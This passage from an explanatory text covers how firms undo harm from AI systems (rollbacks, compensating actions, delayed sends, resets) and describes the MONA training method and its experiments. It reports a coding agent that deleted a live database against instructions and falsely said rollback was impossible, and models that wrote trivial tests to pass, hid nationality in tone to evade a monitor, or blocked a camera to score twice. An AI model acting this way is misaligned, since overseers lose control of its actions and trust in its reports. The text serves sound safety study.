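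A *rollback* goes further by undoing some of the harm already done. Software saves a copy of the system at intervals, and after a failure people restore the last good copy and redo the work since then. Frequent copies take time, while infrequent ones mean more lost work. In 1974 the computer scientist John Young found that the best interval is roughly

√(2 × time to save a copy × average time between failures).

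If saving takes one minute and failures come every 50 hours on average, the formula gives about 77 minutes between saves. It assumes that people notice a failure immediately. If an AI corrupted a price list 60 days ago and the firm keeps copies for only 30 days, every copy contains the wrong prices.

People also need to know that the copies work. In January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, accidentally deleted data from its main database. The regular backups had failed, so the company recovered from a copy that someone had made by hand about six hours earlier, and lost the changes made since then.

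In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a technology investor, despite instructions not to change anything. The agent wrote that a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin tried one and it worked. An AI's account of which actions are reversible is therefore a poor basis for deciding what it may do without approval.

Restoring a database doesn't recall the orders and payments the system has already sent. In 1987 the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed pairing each step of a long process with an action that compensates for it. If the process fails after the purchasing AI has reserved stock, placed an order and paid for it, the system requests a refund, cancels the order and releases the stock. This only roughly restores the original state, since the supplier may charge a cancellation fee.

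The firm can delay irreversible steps, such as sending an email. If the system holds every outgoing email and payment for an hour, people have that hour to stop them. This slows the work, and it helps only if someone or something checks the queue.

The firm can also reset the AI itself by starting a new session with no memory of the last. In Vaid's experiments, cheating carried over much less to a fresh agent than within a single conversation. But a reset doesn't remove a bias in the model's weights, since the new session has the same weights. It can also erase useful knowledge, such as what a document contained before an earlier session damaged it.

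### Training an AI one step at a time

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes limiting an AI to low-risk actions as a sensible precaution that works best where people know which actions are risky and there are few ways to reach any given result. On a computer, there are many ways to reach most results, so the researchers proposed changing the training to give the AI less reason to combine harmless steps into a harmful plan.

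In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action earns credit for rewards that come later. If choosing a certain part today leads to a higher reward 20 steps from now, training makes that choice more likely, even if nobody understands the connection. Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA, rewards each step separately:

reward for a step = immediate reward + the overseer's approval.

The approval reflects how useful the overseer expects the step to be in the long run. The AI can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps look worthwhile to the overseer in advance. Later results do not affect the reward for earlier steps.

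#### What the experiments found

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three artificial settings where ordinary training leads to cheating over several steps. In one, a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned a reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem. Ordinary training taught it to write very easy tests and then poor code that passed them. With MONA, the model earned less measured reward, but its code did better on separate, thorough tests.

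In another experiment, the AI rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided from the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision and cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the AI learned to hide nationality in the tone of the rewritten version. It described an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than a Welsh applicant's identical ones, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality missed this. With MONA, the AI's decisions did not depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as it could without that information.

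The last setting was a small grid where an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it saw the box go in, but the agent could block the camera with another box and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the original data that a neural network with ordinary training cheated in 91.5% of runs. A network trained with MONA never cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9% of runs.

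The protection disappeared when approval depended on results. In the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model finish each decision and used its score as the approval. The AI in training again hid nationality in the tone, because the copy responded to that tone. Overseers therefore have to judge a step by whether it seems sensible, before seeing its results.

#### The price, and what remains

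An AI trained this way is unlikely to learn a good strategy that its overseer cannot follow. Farquhar and colleagues cite move 37 of the second game between AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, and Lee Sedol in 2016. Expert players at first thought the move was a mistake, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. In early 2025 the researchers considered this drawback too great for the AI systems of the time and recommended better monitoring instead.

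MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the AI could have written code that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. Each step therefore has to be small enough for the overseer to judge, and the AI still gains from making a bad step look good. For the purchasing firm, MONA would reduce the incentive to choose 20 parts that overheat together, but it would not correct a bias towards A if the overseer approves of every order to A.

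The approval in the original grid experiment came from an exact calculation of the right behaviour, which no real overseer has. Heath replaced that calculation with simple models trained on examples to predict good and bad behaviour. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained the agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and mostly ran each setting once. An agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to cheat, so the experiment does not show whether MONA would stay safe with an imperfect overseer once the agent became competent.
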